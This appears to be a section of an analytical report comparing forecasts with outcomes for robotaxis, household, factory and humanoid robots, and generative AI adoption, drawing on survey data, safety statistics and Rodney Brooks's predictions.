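An extrapolation from 2025 shows how unreliable the early part of such a curve is. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that weekly rides had risen from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggested they could reach a million by early 2026. This was consistent with the trend, since rides had doubled about every five months and two more doublings would have taken ten. But in February 2026, weekly rides were a little over 400,000.

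California rides slowed early in 2026, fell in May and June, and averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August. Hubbard found that the dip lined up with Waymo's pause in freeway driving, which began on 19 May after a number of safety incidents and lasted until the end of July. Anyone fitting an S-curve that summer would have made the opposite mistake from a few months earlier and concluded that the market was nearly full, because a problem with what the cars could safely do had made the adoption curve look saturated.

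Other US services are much smaller. Amazon's Zoox runs taxis without steering wheels in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, but in mid-2026 Brooks still did not consider it really open to the public. Tesla started in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October Musk said the fleet would reach 500 by the end of the year, but by November he was talking about doubling it to about 60. In mid-2026 Brooks still excluded Tesla from his count because its taxis had either a safety driver on board or a chase car behind.

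China has the only services on Waymo's scale. Baidu, the search company, said its Apollo Go taxis gave more than 250,000 driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, about Waymo's weekly total that April. Two smaller companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, also run driverless taxis in several Chinese cities.

| | First demonstration | Useful performance | On general sale | Use by 10% | Use by half |
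|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi in a mapped area | 1987 (motorway only) | 2020 to 2024 | 2020 (Phoenix) | not reached | not reached |
| Private car that drives anywhere | 1987 (motorway only) | not reached | not reached | not reached | not reached |

Waymo had given just over 20 million rides by February 2026. Even if each ride had gone to a different person, fewer than 10% of American adults would have tried it.

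### What caused the delay

Rare situations held back the technology most. Ordinary traffic is repetitive, and the cars handled it well by 2010, but there are an enormous number of odd things that each happen rarely. Brooks describes a delivery lorry parked outside his house on a steep San Francisco street, with a nine-foot load sticking out of its back. An empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past, and he stood in its way each time. A person would have seen that the lorry was staying put and turned round. Litman imagines a driver who hears a warning about teenagers dressed as zombie kangaroos. He says most people would know what to do, while a computer would search a database that had no such entry. Modern systems learn from examples instead of looking objects up in a list, so his version of the problem is out of date, but examples of rare situations are still scarce, and that limits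 what the cars can do.

Proving that the cars were safe took nearly as long as making them safe. Serious crashes are so rare that a small fleet can't show whether it has fewer than human drivers. Suppose deaths occur at a rate of p per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So the distance needed, with no deaths at all, is

n = 3 / p

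American drivers have about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to drive roughly 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to drive that far.

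Comparisons of less serious crashes yield results sooner. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. Human drivers would have had about 200, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and Waymo drove too few miles in Austin to judge.

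Those figures also show how little a small trial can prove. Waymo (2023) reported two such collisions in its first million miles with nobody at the wheel. At the human rate in the IIHS comparison, people would have had about four. A fleet no safer than people would have had two or fewer by chance about a quarter of the time. Google's ten 100-mile routes of 2010 were even weaker evidence of safety, because people have a crash of this kind only about once in 250,000 miles.

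Evidence on the worst crashes is growing. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers over 220 million miles, and the cars had driven 270 million miles by September (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's cars drive only on roads it has mapped, and it compares them with human drivers only on surface streets, so the figures don't show how safe the cars are on freeways. Other American companies don't publish their mileage, and IIHS says this makes their crash rates impossible to know.

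Regulation mostly slows diffusion. California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion into Sacramento, San Diego and other areas in August 2026, several years after the cars had begun carrying passengers in San Francisco. Permission also depends on evidence about safety, so part of the delay is the time it takes to drive enough miles to gather that evidence. Cruise's safety record counted against it. One of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, after another car had hit her, and the company was not fully open about it. General Motors suspended the service and shut it down the following year.

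Now that the service works, money limits how fast it can spread. The division of Alphabet that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, though both figures include other businesses. Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. It has to pay for cars, sensors, depots, cleaners and remote staff before it earns anything in a new city. In California, its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger in the third quarter, up from 41% in the second, and they need more remote help the more they drive, with or without a passenger. Brooks expects Waymo's profitability to depend on how often humans have to intervene. If he is right, better software would speed up diffusion by making each ride cheaper.

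### Why the cars had to learn on public roads

Most technologies in this comparison were good enough to sell before they spread, but Waymo's cars had to carry passengers to get good enough, because engineers couldn't write down the rare situations in advance. They had to send out cars, record where the software failed or hesitated, add those cases to its training and simulator, and test the new version before expanding the service area. Waymo has driven billions of miles in simulation, where engineers can replay a strange event in thousands of variations, but someone usually has to encounter the event first.

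Some failures appear only in a large fleet. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes to ask a person for confirmation. This worked in small power cuts. On 20 December 2025 a large part of San Francisco lost power, and the cars encountered more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. They asked for confirmation faster than staff could answer, and cars stood still at junctions across the city until Waymo paused the service. Waymo then changed the software so that the cars would proceed more decisively. A trial with a few dozen cars could not have found this fault, because so few cars would never have overwhelmed the staff.

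This makes driving a limited exception to the rule that adoption is little help in forecasting capability. The improvement depended on the number and variety of miles driven, and a few thousand cars out of 290 million drove enough of them. A curve of the share of Americans who use robotaxis would have stayed close to zero the whole time the cars were becoming safer than human drivers.

Heavy use alone wasn't enough either. Tesla's customers have driven billions of miles using its driver-assistance software, many times Waymo's total, yet at the start of 2026 Brooks still put Tesla three or four years behind. The two companies use different sensors, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, when a Tesla owner takes over in a difficult moment, that prevents a crash but leaves the software's response untested, whereas a car with nobody at the wheel has to deal with whatever happens next.

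## Household and factory robots: forecasts and outcomes

In *A Robot in Every Home* (Gates, 2007), an article for Scientific American, Bill Gates compared the robotics industry with computing in the mid-1970s, when he and Paul Allen started Microsoft. In both, a few big firms sold specialised machines to businesses, start-ups made toys and gadgets for hobbyists, and nobody knew when or whether sales would take off. Robots on car assembly lines corresponded to mainframes, and robot vacuum cleaners and Lego's robot kits were among the niche products.

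Gates gave no date for a robot in every home, but his comparison with computing implies a rough timeline. The share of American households with a computer passed 10% between 1984 and 1989 and reached 50% in 2000. If robotics in 2007 was where computing had been in 1975, the share with a robot should have passed 10% between 2016 and 2021 and should reach 50% around 2032.

### Gates's reasons

Gates expected cheaper parts and shared software to do for robots what they had done for computers:

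- A megahertz of processing power had cost more than $7,000 in 1970 and cost pennies by 2007, so programmers could attempt harder problems, such as recognising objects.
- The price of a laser range finder, which measures distances, had fallen from about $10,000 to about $2,000 in a few years.
- Robot builders usually started from scratch, because code written for one machine rarely worked on another. Microsoft BASIC had solved that problem for early computers, and Gates hoped that a new set of tools, Microsoft Robotics Studio, would solve it for robots.
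- A cheap robot could leave the heavy computation to a home PC over a wireless link.

Most of this came true in some form. Computing power kept getting cheaper. In 2010 Microsoft began selling the Kinect, a depth camera for its games console, for about $150, and Scientific American's *A Robot in Every Home?* describes EDDIE, a standard platform that let developers build robots around the Kinect. Robot builders also got shared software, although most chose the free Robot Operating System over Microsoft's, and Microsoft closed its robotics group in 2014. But no home robot that could do varied chores appeared, so cheap parts and shared software can't have been the main things missing.

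### Home robots and the vacuum cleaner

An illustration in the article shows five household robots: a floor cleaner, a lawn mower, a surveillance robot, a dispenser of food and medicine, and a laundry folder. Floor cleaners and lawn mowers now sell in large numbers. The International Federation of Robotics counted almost 20.1 million consumer robots sold in 2024, 97% of them for domestic tasks (*Executive Summary World Robotics 2025 Service Robots*, 2025). It registered only 536 sales of robots for care at home. Gates was right that most home robots would be specialised and look nothing like people.

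He also cited three forecasts by other bodies:

- IFR expected seven million more personal robots by 2008, on top of two million in 2004. Its later count was a little over seven million sold in total, so this forecast was somewhat too high.
- South Korea's information ministry hoped to put a robot in every home by 2013. Even in 2024, the whole world bought fewer consumer robots than South Korea has homes.
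- The Japanese Robot Association predicted that personal robots would be worth more than $50 billion a year by 2025. At the 2024 sales volume, the average robot would have to cost about $2,500, and most cost a few hundred.

IFR describes its service-robot figures as sample data and strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's. The figures are still good enough to test these forecasts because the forecasts missed by so much.

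The robot vacuum is the one clear household success. Electrolux put one on sale in 2001, and iRobot's much cheaper Roomba followed in 2002. iRobot has since put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, according to its co-founder Brooks. If household robots last five years and sales stay at the 2024 level, about 100 million are in use, fewer than one for every twenty homes in the world. The share is higher in rich countries and probably above a tenth in the United States. The robot vacuum may therefore have taken about as long as the PC to reach 10% of American homes.

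Robot vacuums succeeded partly because their designers avoided the hard problems. A robot vacuum has no hands, it is too light to hurt anyone when it bumps into them, and it can clean a missed patch the next day. For most of their history, robot vacuums have been unable to climb stairs. In January 2026 Brooks praised the navigation of Amazon's Astro, a home robot on wheels, and of the start-up Matic's vacuum cleaner, but noted that neither could handle a step. After two decades of sales, robot vacuums have not developed into machines that can also clear a table.

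### Forecasts of factory robots for 1990

Forecasters of factory robots in the early 1980s had a better starting point, because the product already worked. General Motors had used its first robot in 1961, and by 1981 American factories had about 4,700, mostly for welding, painting and moving parts. Hunt and Hunt (1983) collected forecasts for 1990 in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* and added their own. The Associated Press later reported that the United States had 37,000 robots in September 1991 (*U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race*, 1991).

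| Forecaster | US factory robots in 1990 | Multiple of the 1991 count |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt, economists | 50,000 to 100,000 | 1.4 to 2.7 |
| Robot Institute of America, the trade association | 75,000 to 100,000 | 2.0 to 2.7 |
| Paul Aron, Daiwa Securities | about 95,000 | 2.6 |
| Laura Conigliaro, Prudential-Bache | 122,000 | 3.3 |
| Panel of industry experts | 150,000 | 4.1 |
| Joseph Engelberger, head of the robot maker Unimation | 150,000 | 4.1 |

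Hunt and Hunt's forecast came closest to the outcome. They also objected to much wilder claims in the press, including a forecast of 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990, which would have meant at least ten technicians for every robot.

Growth in the number of American industrial robots slowed from about 43% a year between 1980 and 1985 to roughly 11% a year afterwards. *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration* (Tani, 1987) gives 3,400 robots in 1980 and 20,000 in 1985. The forecasts looked sound at that point, because five more years at the earlier rate would have produced about 118,000 robots, well within the forecast range.

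Tani also tried what amounts to an adoption-curve forecast. He plotted eleven years of data on robots per thousand manufacturing workers in six countries. One growth curve fitted them all, explaining 96% of the variation, if each country followed Japan after a fixed delay. He suggested using these delays to predict future use. The United States was 4.3 years behind Japan, so it should have reached Japan's 1985 level of 7.5 robots per thousand workers around 1990, with about 145,000 robots. That is nearly four times the actual US count in 1991.

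The Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* blamed the slow American market on early American robots that were often too complicated, buyers who expected unrealistic gains, and older machinery in many factories that was hard to combine with robots. It also argued that American labour was plentiful and cheaper than robots. Tani's wage figures cast some doubt on this. He reported that manufacturing workers earned $9.19 an hour in the United States in 1984 and $6.82 in Japan, though the strong dollar exaggerated the gap.

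Robot sales also depended on car makers' finances. GMFanuc, the largest seller of robots in the country, lost $90 million in orders when car makers ran short of cash, and its sales fell to a low in 1987.

The number of robots in American plants reached the middle of the forecast range about a decade late, at about 110,000 by 2001, according to *Robots Take Over Automotive Plant Floors* (2001). American factories installed 38,400 robots in 2025 (IFR's *U.S. Now Second-Largest Robotics Market, Following China* (2026)), slightly more than the total they had in use in 1991. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that five million are now in use worldwide.

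### Brooks's robot dates

Brooks's 2018 list also covers robots, again with "no earlier than" dates.

| A robot that can | No earlier than | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| find its way around almost any American home, in a laboratory demonstration | 2026 | Correct; Brooks knew of no demonstration by mid-2026 |
| do the same as an expensive product, then an affordable one | 2030, 2035 | Open |
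| carry a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door, in a demonstration | 2025 | Correct |
| do the same in regular service | 2028 | Brooks called it correct early |
| help old people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | 2028 | Brooks called it correct early |
| use dexterous hands that are generally available | 2030 | Open |
| seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | 2048 | Open |

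All of Brooks's predictions that have come due were correct. In mid-2026 he wrote that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots were "in real danger" because nobody had shown a working version in a laboratory. Under his own rules, though, that makes those predictions more likely to count as correct. He seems to mean that he had hoped for robots around those dates, and he admits he was too optimistic about help for the elderly.

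He said in 2026 that nobody had given a plausible demonstration of parcel delivery from the street, which is a little harsh. The Swiss start-up RIVR had been testing a robot with wheels on its legs that carries parcels from a van to the doorstep, with the delivery company Veho in Austin. The robot does part of the job, but it stops outside the door, so his prediction stands.

Brooks also has a commercial interest in these judgements. His current company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he thinks investors are wasting money on robots with legs. He has more experience than most of the people he criticises, since one of his earlier companies sold thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies to factories between 2012 and 2018.

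### Humanoid robots in late 2026

Most of the current excitement concerns humanoid robots, which are roughly human-shaped and which their makers hope will do any job a person can. Estimates of shipments vary widely. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one research firm's count of 19,100 worldwide, another's of more than 22,000, and a Chinese alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). The head of another Chinese industry body said that China had shipped more than 40,000 (廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). Even for the market leader, AgiBot, IDC counted about 8,600 and Counterpoint about 9,700.

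IDC and Counterpoint both found very fast growth, with shipments rising more than fivefold in a year by IDC's count and almost fourfold by Counterpoint's. Forecasts of robot numbers can evidently be too low as well. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of China's 2026 shipments from 28,000 to 50,000.

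Over 60% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research, education and collecting training data, according to Counterpoint's breakdown in a Chinese report, 杨 (2026), *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. Another 19% guided visitors or served shoppers, 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 4,000 humanoids in those six months. Factories install more than 300,000 ordinary industrial robots every six months, about 75 times as many.

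Some of the factory work is real. Galbot, a Chinese maker, announced in March that its S1 had passed the acceptance test for a production line at the battery maker CATL. An acceptance test is better evidence than a film because the customer has to rely on the robot afterward, though it covers only one job in one place. Two months earlier, Brooks had written that the robots of leading humanoid companies had demonstrated no practical work. That now looks too strong, but the S1 has two arms on a wheeled base, and Brooks had predicted that makers would replace legs with wheels and still call the machines humanoid.

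Humanoid robots have become cheap enough for some households to buy. In 2025 the Chinese company Unitree advertised its small R1 for $5,900, and 1X began taking orders for its home robot Neo at $20,000 or $499 a month. The Chinese company UBTech has started a consumer brand that offers companionship, education and entertainment. For chores that Neo can't do by itself, the owner can book a 1X employee to control it remotely. According to Brooks, humanoid companies' plans for customers' homes all involved a remote operator at the start of 2026.

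One chief executive has said that humanoids will be in 10% of American households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. World shipments, roughly 50,000 this year, would have to quadruple every year through 2030, and about four in five of all the robots would have to go to American homes. Smart speakers passed 10% of Americans within about two years of going on general sale, which weakens Brooks's objection that no technology has ever come close to spreading so fast. A better objection is that humanoids can't yet do the housework. They also cost as much as a car, whereas smart speakers were cheap and worked on the first day.

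### Demonstrations and repeatable performance

Brooks calls a demonstration "solid" only if it works again and again, and he calls most of what humanoid makers show "theater". The robots dance and somersault after practising the exact routine for the floor they perform on. The "homes" in the films are sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. The films show robots handling objects by themselves, but he says a hidden operator controls the hands at live events.

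A video of one success also leaves out the failures. A home robot that does 50 small jobs a day and succeeds at 99% of them will fail about every other day, and sometimes the failure will be a broken glass or a fall on the stairs. By the formula for proving that driverless cars are safe, n = 3 / p, a company needs about 300 successes in a row, preferably in homes the robot has never seen, to show with 95% confidence that the robot fails less than once in 100 jobs.

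Factory robots routinely meet standards like this. One Sawyer, an arm made by Brooks's former company, had worked 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory by the time it was retired in late 2025, equivalent to about four years of nonstop work. It was able to run so reliably because its surroundings hardly changed.

Independent tests of household skills are less common than videos of robots doing chores. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, organised by Stanford researchers, teams competed on 50 simulated household tasks, and the winning program scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. Newer systems may well do better, but a simulated home leaves out much of the difficulty of handling real objects.

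Safety is a separate obstacle. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but a balancing robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. Lighter robots are less dangerous but too weak to lift someone out of bed, and elderly care is one of the main reasons people want a humanoid at home.

### Why robots did not follow the PC

People who bought an IBM PC in 1981 could already use it to do their accounts and edit their letters. Later models were cheaper and ran more programs. There has never been a general home robot as useful to its buyers as that first PC.

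Gates listed finding one's way around a room and grasping objects of different sizes, textures and fragility among the abilities that had proved extremely difficult to give robots. He thought cheaper computing was already helping researchers solve these problems, and he cited the roboticist Red Whittaker's view that the hardware was mostly ready and the remaining issue was software. For the PC, the remaining software was applications that programmers already knew how to write, because numbers and text are the same wherever a PC is used. Nobody knew how to write a program that could fold a shirt in an unfamiliar bedroom, and tools such as BASIC and Robotics Studio only make it easier to write down a method that someone already has.

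Companies now hope that robots will learn the method from data, as language models learned to write. Brooks expects this to fail for at least ten years, because the training mostly ignores the forces and inertia that matter when a hand touches something. He also says that widely used robot hands had barely improved in 40 years, which would mean that Whittaker was too optimistic about the hardware. Brooks underestimated language models in 2017, so he may be wrong about robot learning too. But language models could train on an enormous amount of existing text, and no comparable record exists of what human hands feel. Robot makers have to create that record themselves, which is why some of this year's humanoids went to data-collection centres.

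| | First demonstration | Useful performance | On general sale | Use by 10% | Use by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot | 1961 | 1961, for one job in a car plant | 1960s | no comparable figure | no comparable figure |
| Robot vacuum | 1996 (Electrolux prototype) | no agreed test | 2001 | probably by the early 2020s (US households) | not reached |
| Home robot for varied chores | staged demonstrations only | not reached | 2025 (orders for Neo) | not reached | not reached |

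An adoption curve starts with the first useful product, so anyone who applied the PC's curve to general home robots in 2007 had to assume a date for the first useful one. Humanoid robot shipments are now rising steeply, but most of these robots are used for entertainment, laboratory research or guiding customers in shops, so extending the trend doesn't predict when a robot will be able to do housework.

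## Generative AI: how fast people and firms have taken it up

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people could immediately use it to draft an email or explain their homework, whereas buyers of home robots are still waiting for help with varied chores. ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed or spoken requests. It is the best-known example of generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Its free version ran in any web browser, so people could try it within minutes. Its spread is a good test of whether gadget adoption curves can forecast how fast people will take up AI, a more modest use than forecasting AI progress.

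### Two years after launch

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, compared the adoption of generative AI with that of the personal computer and the internet when those technologies were about as old. The economists surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 online in August and November 2024. They copied the wording of their questions from a government survey that first asked people in 1984 whether they used a computer for their job. Respondents read a definition of generative AI with examples such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A quarter had never heard of generative AI and skipped the remaining questions.

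An online survey might attract people who like technology, so the economists checked their results against other surveys. A second online panel put use at 40.7%, compared with 39.6% in their own. Pew, which recruits people from postal addresses and includes those without internet access, found in February 2024 that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT. The economists found 29% later that year.

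In the economists' survey, 26.5% of workers used generative AI for their job and 33.7% of all respondents used it outside work. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC went on sale, 25% of workers used a computer for their job, but only about 5% of adults used one at home. The internet had reached about 20% of Americans two years after the launch date the economists chose for it. Generative AI was therefore spreading about as fast as the PC at work and much faster at home.

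The choice of launch dates affects this comparison, as it did for smartphones. Bick and colleagues date the internet from April 1995, when the US government let it carry commercial traffic, and generative AI from the release of ChatGPT. They chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT. If generative AI started instead in June 2020, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected developers, it was more than four years old when they ran the surveys. The internet had reached about 38% adoption at that age, based on a straight line between 20% in year two and 60% in year seven, so generative AI's lead almost disappears. ChatGPT's release is the better starting point for counting ordinary users, because few of them could have used GPT-3.

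*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* also revised its estimates. The version published in Management Science in 2026 put the figure for late 2024 at 45%. It concluded that generative AI had spread at work faster than the PC, not just as fast, as an earlier version had found.

### The newest figures

The economists have repeated the survey every quarter. The FRED series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, rises from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 51.9% in the second quarter of 2025 and 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Use has grown by about two and a half percentage points a quarter with no lasting slowdown, so there is no sign yet of a ceiling.

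Pew's figure is lower, at 49% of US adults using chatbots in February (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). The survey covers only chatbots and includes people aged 65 and over, about three-quarters of whom never use them. For ChatGPT alone, Pew's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) gives 18% in 2023, 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in 2026. Pew changed the question in 2026, which may explain part of the last increase.

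Adoption curves for earlier technologies would have forecast generative AI's adoption badly. The home computer, mobile phone, internet and smartphone took an average of 13 years to reach 50% adoption, and at that pace generative AI would have reached it in late 2035. It took two and a half years according to the quarterly survey and a little over three according to Pew's. The rule that products take about five years to go from 10% to 50% gave a closer forecast, but still one that was too late. Pew found that 14% of adults had tried ChatGPT by March 2023, so under that rule adoption would have reached 50% in about 2028.

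Pew also asked people who don't use chatbots whether they would start within a year, and 5% thought it highly likely and 16% somewhat likely. If both groups started and nobody stopped, about 60% of adults would use a chatbot in early 2027. Six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using one. That could mean adoption is near its ceiling, but few Americans in 2004 cared whether a phone had a camera, and five years later more than half of adults were taking pictures with their phones.

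### How the answer changes with the measure

The broadest surveys count someone as a user even if they asked a chatbot only one question, months ago. Other sources use stricter measures. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* estimates hours of use from the quarterly survey, and Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports a Gallup poll of 23,717 employees. OpenAI (2026) gave its number of paying subscribers when it announced a $122 billion funding round in March.

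| Measure | Level | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI at all | 62% | Spring 2026 | FRED |
| US adults who read AI summaries in search results | 60% | February 2026 | Gottfried and colleagues |
| US employees who use AI at work at all | 50% | February 2026 | Tech Newsday |
| US adults who use chatbots at all | 49% | February 2026 | Gottfried and colleagues |
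| Employed Americans who used it for work in the past week | 39% | Spring 2026 | The FRED Blog |
| US adults who use a chatbot daily | 24% | February 2026 | Gottfried and colleagues |
| US employees who use AI at work daily | 13% | February 2026 | Tech Newsday |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 6.3% | Spring 2026 | The FRED Blog |
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide who pay | about 6% | March 2026 | OpenAI |
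| US work hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 2.2% | Spring 2026 | The FRED Blog |

Daily use is the fairest comparison with smartphones, since nearly everyone who owns a smartphone uses it every day. In May 2011, almost four years after the first iPhone, 35% of American adults owned a smartphone. After three and a quarter years, 24% of adults used chatbots daily. Generative AI is spreading about as fast as the smartphone did if we count only daily users, but it reached half of Americans in roughly half the time if we count all users.

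The date when weekly use reached 10% is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimates that 10% of Americans used ChatGPT weekly just under two years after its launch, and 30% did about six months later. But a YouGov survey found that 18% of adults already used it weekly in April 2024.

The trend in AI use at work also depends on the survey. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* finds it still rising towards 50% in two American surveys and falling in a third. FRED's quarterly series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* fell from 33.3% to 31.0% in late 2024, then recovered to 32.7%.

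| | First demonstration | Useful performance | On general release | Use by 10% | Use by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbot | 2020 (GPT-3) | no agreed test | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | early 2023 (ever used) | spring 2025 (ages 18 to 64), about February 2026 (all adults) |

### Europe and firms

Use is lower in Europe. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 used generative AI in a three-month period in 2025, and 46.1% of them did so for work. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) converts these figures into a work-use rate of about 15% of working-age Europeans. In the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, 36.8% of individuals used generative AI in 2025, according to ITIF (2026). The share was more than 75% among students and 14% among people aged 55 to 75.

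Official surveys of firms show slower adoption. Eurostat found that 13.5% of EU firms with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2024 and 20% in 2025. In the United States, the Census Bureau's figure was 5.4% of firms in February 2024, and later that year about a quarter of workers told Bick and colleagues that they used generative AI for their job. The two US figures can both be true because most firms are tiny and employees often use a chatbot without their employer buying anything. Bick and colleagues quote Aaron Levie, head of the online storage company Box, who saw office workers use his product this way in the early 2010s.

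Firms don't expect their use of AI to grow much more. Stanford's lab reports a survey of senior executives in seven countries, taken between May and July 2026. On balance, only 4% of firms expected to start using AI within three years, and in most countries executives expected the use of generative AI to fall. Adoption may be near saturation, or executives may be as poor at forecasting as mobile phone companies were.

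### Why free software spreads faster than hardware

Bick and colleagues suggest low cost as the main reason generative AI spread so quickly outside work. In 1984 a household had to buy an expensive computer, and in 1995 one going online also needed a modem and a monthly subscription. By 2022 almost 97% of working-age Americans lived in a home with internet access, so trying ChatGPT cost them nothing. The comparison with PCs supports this explanation. PCs and generative AI spread at about the same speed at work, where employers paid for the computers, but generative AI spread much faster at home, where families had to buy their own PCs.

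Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, compares generative AI with the internet at the same level of use instead of the same age. He matched 16 European countries to the year when internet use was about as common as generative AI use was in 2025. The typical gap in use between people with high and low education was 56 percentage points for the internet and 29 for generative AI. One would expect this difference if the price of a computer had kept poorer households offline. But the comparison leaves out most countries where the internet spread early, and the low-education group includes many young people still at school.

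Some households take up generative AI and others don't, even when it is free. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which uses household browsing records, finds that the sites people visited before ChatGPT existed predict much of the difference in adoption, because a chatbot can replace some sites better than others.

Free software is also easy to try and then ignore, which is why companies count users by the week or month. OpenAI announced 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September. CTV News reported that it passed a billion later than planned. In late July, seven months after the target date, The Information described it as still just short. OpenAI has better data on ChatGPT's growth than anyone, but it misjudged when the product would reach a billion weekly users.

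Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) announced the app's billion monthly users in August. That count includes people who open the app only once a month, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's weekly count. Many people probably use both companies' apps, so the totals can't be added either. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that traffic from developers who build on Google's models rose 40% in three months. The number of Gemini users grew by about 54% over a whole year, so the amount of use can grow much faster than the number of users.

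### Diffusion lag or missing capability

About 62% of working-age Americans use generative AI, yet it saves only about 2% of work hours. People who attribute this gap to slow diffusion think the models could already do far more, but that firms need time to approve them and reorganise around them, much as factories needed decades to rebuild around electric motors. Amodei's account of lawyers and security staff delaying adoption at large firms fits this view. In March OpenAI, which was selling a product meant to make models more usable, similarly wrote that as models improve, the limit shifts from intelligence to usability.

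Dwarkesh Patel, who later put his doubts to Amodei in their interview, had already rejected this explanation outside programming. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, called it "cope" and argued that the models lack abilities that most jobs require. His argument goes like this:

- Skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly, even though they are new to it, and an AI with human abilities would fit in faster still.
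- AI companies pay experts to train models on particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel. They wouldn't need to if the models could learn on the job as people do.
- Most jobs consist of small tasks that depend on local knowledge. A biologist told him that her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do it. Patel's answer was that nobody can build a training programme for each such task in each laboratory.
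- Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. If AI could do their jobs, firms would spend trillions on it, but the AI companies' revenue was about ten thousand times too small.

The last point is weaker than it looks. OpenAI alone was earning $2 billion a month by March 2026, or $24 billion a year, so the ratio of wages ($30 trillion) to revenue is closer to one thousand. Revenue also understates a product's value when competition forces its price down, as when a model does a $50 job for 50 cents.

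People with access to the same models use them very differently, which is evidence for diffusion lag. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that at least a fifth of workers use generative AI in 80% of occupations and for 40% of job tasks, but in most of these occupations and tasks fewer than half do. Some workers also use it for many more tasks than others who do similar work. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in use between the United States and Europe. The kinds of workers and firms in each place explained part of the difference, and use was also closely linked to how firms manage staff and whether they encourage AI. American and European firms can buy much the same models, so missing capability can't easily explain these differences. However, firms may encourage AI where it is most useful, which could explain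 part of the link with management.

But getting everyone to use AI wouldn't close the gap, as the quarterly survey shows:

- In the third quarter of 2024, 28.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work in a given week, and it saved 1.6% of all work hours. That is about 5.7% of each user's hours.
- In the second quarter of 2026 the figures were 39.2% and 2.2%, or about 5.6% of each user's hours.
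- If every worker had used it and saved as much as those users did, the total would have been about 5.6% of work hours.

A saving of that size would be valuable, but it wouldn't replace trillions of dollars' worth of work. The saving per user didn't grow over almost two years, even though the models improved enormously. People who started later may have had less to gain, which would hide larger savings among early users. Or people may have been using better models for the same small tasks. Workers estimated their own time savings, so a small change would be hard to detect.

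Programming shows what happens after people adopt AI, because programmers were early users and Patel exempts coding from his complaint. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At 180%, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release as before. Some releases may have been bigger or better, but otherwise much of the additional code was waiting for someone to review it, test it or decide whether to release it. Flat downloads are weaker evidence about AI, since people have limited time for new apps, however good.

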